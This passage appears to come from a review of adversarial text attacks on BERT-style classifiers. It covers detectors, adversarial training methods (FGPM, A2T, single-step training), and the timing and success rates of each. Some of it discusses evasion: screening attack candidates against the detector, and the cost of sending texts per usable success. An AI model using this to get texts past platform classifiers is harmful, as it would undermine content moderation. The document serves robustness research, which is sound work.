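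Zhu and colleagues tested four word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, on BERT classifiers for news, film reviews and restaurant reviews. At a threshold that flagged 10% of normal texts, the detector RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of the adversarial ones. Checking only how unusual each text was under GPT-2 caught between 13.9% and 69.5%.

The detector processed 2,444 news items in 35.3 seconds, while an older method that deletes every word in turn took 384 seconds. The detector's time per item, about 0.014 seconds, is the same as the generator's time per text. The hardware differs, but a platform could apparently check texts about as fast as an attacker can generate them.

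False alarms are again the difficulty at scale. If a platform received a million normal texts and 10,000 adversarial ones, it would flag 100,000 normal texts and about 9,800 adversarial ones. Blocking every flagged text would be a poor response, since most of them would be normal. The platform could instead hide the suspicious words and use the victim model's classification of the resulting text. In one example, an attack made BERT classify a sports story as "science and technology" with a confidence of 0.63. With the suspicious words hidden, BERT chose "sports" with a confidence of 0.98.

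An attacker could run ELECTRA too and discard every candidate the detector would flag. The version that Zhu and colleagues used has 335 million parameters, about three times as many as BERT. Screening would add one pass through ELECTRA and a second query, raising the arithmetic per candidate about fivefold, so the detector slows the search even if it can be evaded.

Zhu and colleagues tested only substitution attacks, so their results provide little evidence about generators, which write texts from scratch and so leave no replaced words to detect. ELECTRA might still flag awkward phrases in these texts, but hiding five words may not correct an error that depends on the whole text.

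### Whether one generator's texts give themselves away

Attack programs leave traces that a detector can learn to recognise. Asthana and colleagues trained one on their collection, using features of the text and of the victim's response to it. It distinguished adversarial from normal texts with 91.7% accuracy, and correctly identified the attack method, or the absence of an attack, in 66.7% of cases. The collection covers twelve attacks, none of which is a trained generator. The detector was trained on examples of all twelve, so it might do much worse with a new one.

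Ren and colleagues' retraining experiment is the best evidence that a generator's texts share a weakness. Retraining the classifier on 4,000 generated short reviews, or 8,000 long ones, was enough for it to recognise most of the others. In a campaign of a million texts, 4,000 is 0.4%. The more texts an attacker sends, the sooner the platform can collect enough to train on, provided that somebody labels them correctly.

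The losses from transfer, quality and filtering multiply:

*texts sent per usable success = 1 ÷ (transfer rate × validity × share that passes the filter)*

With a transfer rate of 25%, a validity of 75% and a hypothetical filter that lets 10% through, the attacker has to send 53 texts on average for each usable success. At 0.014 seconds per text, generating them takes less than a second. Fast generation can therefore make up for very low success rates, as long as sending a text costs almost nothing and nobody reacts to the other 52.

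### Fresh examples for every training step

Fast attacks are useful to defenders in adversarial training, where the classifier learns from adversarial texts along with normal ones. Texts made before training soon lose their value because they exploit the classifier as it was then. Each training step changes the parameters and may open new weaknesses, so the defender would ideally attack the current version at every step, which can make generation the slowest part of training.

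Wang and colleagues built FGPM, which scores synonyms with a single gradient, for adversarial training. AG's News has 120,000 training texts. At the speeds they measured against the CNN, attacking each text once would take about 80 minutes with FGPM, 20 hours with PWWS and almost a week with the genetic algorithm IGA. Training usually goes through the data several times.

Their training loss has three parts:

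*loss = ½ J(x) + ½ J(x′) + ½ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖*

*J* is the ordinary classification loss, *x* is the original text, *x′* is its adversarial version for the current parameters, and *F* is the classifier's raw scores for the classes. The last part, called logit pairing, penalises the classifier for scoring the two versions differently. The table shows the CNN's accuracy on AG's News.

| Test | Normal training | FGPM training without pairing | With pairing |
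|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set, no attack | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.8% |
| 200 texts, FGPM | 37.5% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| 200 texts, PWWS | 37.5% | 77.0% | 88.0% |
| 200 texts, IGA | 30.0% | 75.0% | 88.0% |

With pairing, the CNN classified 89% of the 200 texts correctly before any attack, so each attack succeeded on only two. Pairing can't have worked only by making the gradients uninformative, as some defences against gradient attacks do, because PWWS and IGA don't use gradients and did no better. All these attacks replace words with synonyms much like those the CNN saw in training, so the results don't cover misspellings or paraphrases.

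### A2T: attacking a fifth of the data

Larger victim models make the problem harder. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) designed the A2T attack for training models such as BERT. It follows TextFooler but ranks words using one gradient calculation instead of deleting them one at a time, and it checks similarity with a smaller model. They timed 1,000 attacks on BERT using long film reviews.

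| Attack | Time for 1,000 texts | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 s | 17.3 s |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 s | 8.8 s |
| A2T | 5,988 s | 6.0 s |

The gradient ranking alone saves about half the time. The smaller similarity model also needs only a tenth as much graphics memory, which matters because training the victim model already uses much of the memory available.

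Even at six seconds per text, attacking all 20,000 training reviews once would take 33 hours. Yoo and Qi therefore generated the adversarial texts before each pass through the data instead of at every step, and aimed for only a fifth as many adversarial texts as originals. When they varied this share, a fifth gave the most robust model, so more adversarial texts aren't always better.

A2T's speed advantage over TextFooler shrinks when failed attempts are counted. A2T misled the normally trained BERT on 42.9% of reviews, while TextFooler, with looser rules for its edits, succeeded on 85.0%. A2T therefore took 14 seconds per success and TextFooler 20. Adversarial training then lowered A2T's success rate to 12.7%, so new training material becomes slower to produce as the defence improves. At that rate, attacking all 20,000 reviews would yield only about 2,500 adversarial texts instead of the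 intended 4,000, and each success would take 47 seconds if the time per attempt stayed the same.

### One gradient step instead of several

During training, a defender can also leave the changes in the embeddings and skip the search for real words. The usual method improves each change over *T* gradient steps. Every step takes a backward pass, and updating the classifier takes one more. For *N* texts and *E* passes through the data, this makes

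*N* · *E* · (*T* + 1) backward passes.

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) took only one gradient step per text, which reduces the total to 2 · *N* · *E*. They had found that one step and several steps changed over 90% of the embedding dimensions in the same direction, so the extra steps added little. They also started each change in the direction that had worked for the same text in the previous pass.

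The usual method with five steps needs six backward passes per text, while the single-step method of Yang and colleagues needs two. The five-step method took about two hours to go through 25,000 long film reviews once. In the time it takes to go through the data 10 times, the single-step method can do so 30 times. After single-step training, BERT classified 70.8% of these reviews correctly under attack by TextFooler, compared with 24.5% after normal training and 26.3% after five-step training. The gap between the single-step and five-step results is surprisingly large, given that the two methods' changes point in nearly the same direction. Part of it may come from differences in the set-up, because Yang and colleagues took the two lower figures from an earlier study.

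The training also increased the number of queries that attacks needed. TextFooler's average rose from 1,533 to 2,574 queries per review, while its success rate fell from about 74% to 25%. Counting failed attempts, each success therefore took about 10,000 queries instead of 2,100.

Some of the gradient steps could also be skipped. When Yang and colleagues recomputed the changes only in every second pass, training took three quarters as long, and accuracy under TextFooler attacks fell by just two points, to 68.8%.

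### Why a trained generator fits this loop badly

Ren and colleagues trained their generator against a frozen victim model, but in adversarial training the victim changes constantly. A defender could train a new generator for each pass through the data, but for 8,500 short reviews, each pass would require an hour of training and two minutes to generate the texts. FGPM would take about six minutes at its speed on news items and needs no preparation.

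The defender could also alternate between training the generator and the victim. Each generator update would then require a backward pass through the victim, and the single-step method can use such a pass to produce its changes directly. The generator would also always lag slightly behind the victim.

A fixed generator can still supply one large batch of extra training texts, as in Ren and colleagues' experiment, but the classifier may then resist only that generator's texts.

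### Fast attacks make weak tests

Training BERT with A2T lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 66.0%, a much smaller drop than A2T's own. On restaurant reviews, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.9%. A defender who tested the model only with A2T would badly overestimate its robustness.

Old adversarial texts are an even weaker test. Yoo and Qi collected texts that TextFooler had used to fool the normally trained BERT, and the newly trained version classified 94% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler against the newly trained version, the attack succeeded on two thirds of the reviews.

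TextFooler's extra time isn't the only reason, because it also allows edits that A2T rejects, and some of its successes may change the meaning of the review. Yang and colleagues' results point the same way, though. GBDA, which optimises a table of word probabilities over many gradient steps, left their BERT with accuracy of 46.8% on film reviews and 26.5% on news, compared with 70.8% and 62.3% under TextFooler.

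Slow attacks are much more practical for testing than for training. TextFooler would need about four days to attack all 20,000 of Yoo and Qi's training reviews once, but less than five hours to attack 1,000 reviews in a final test.
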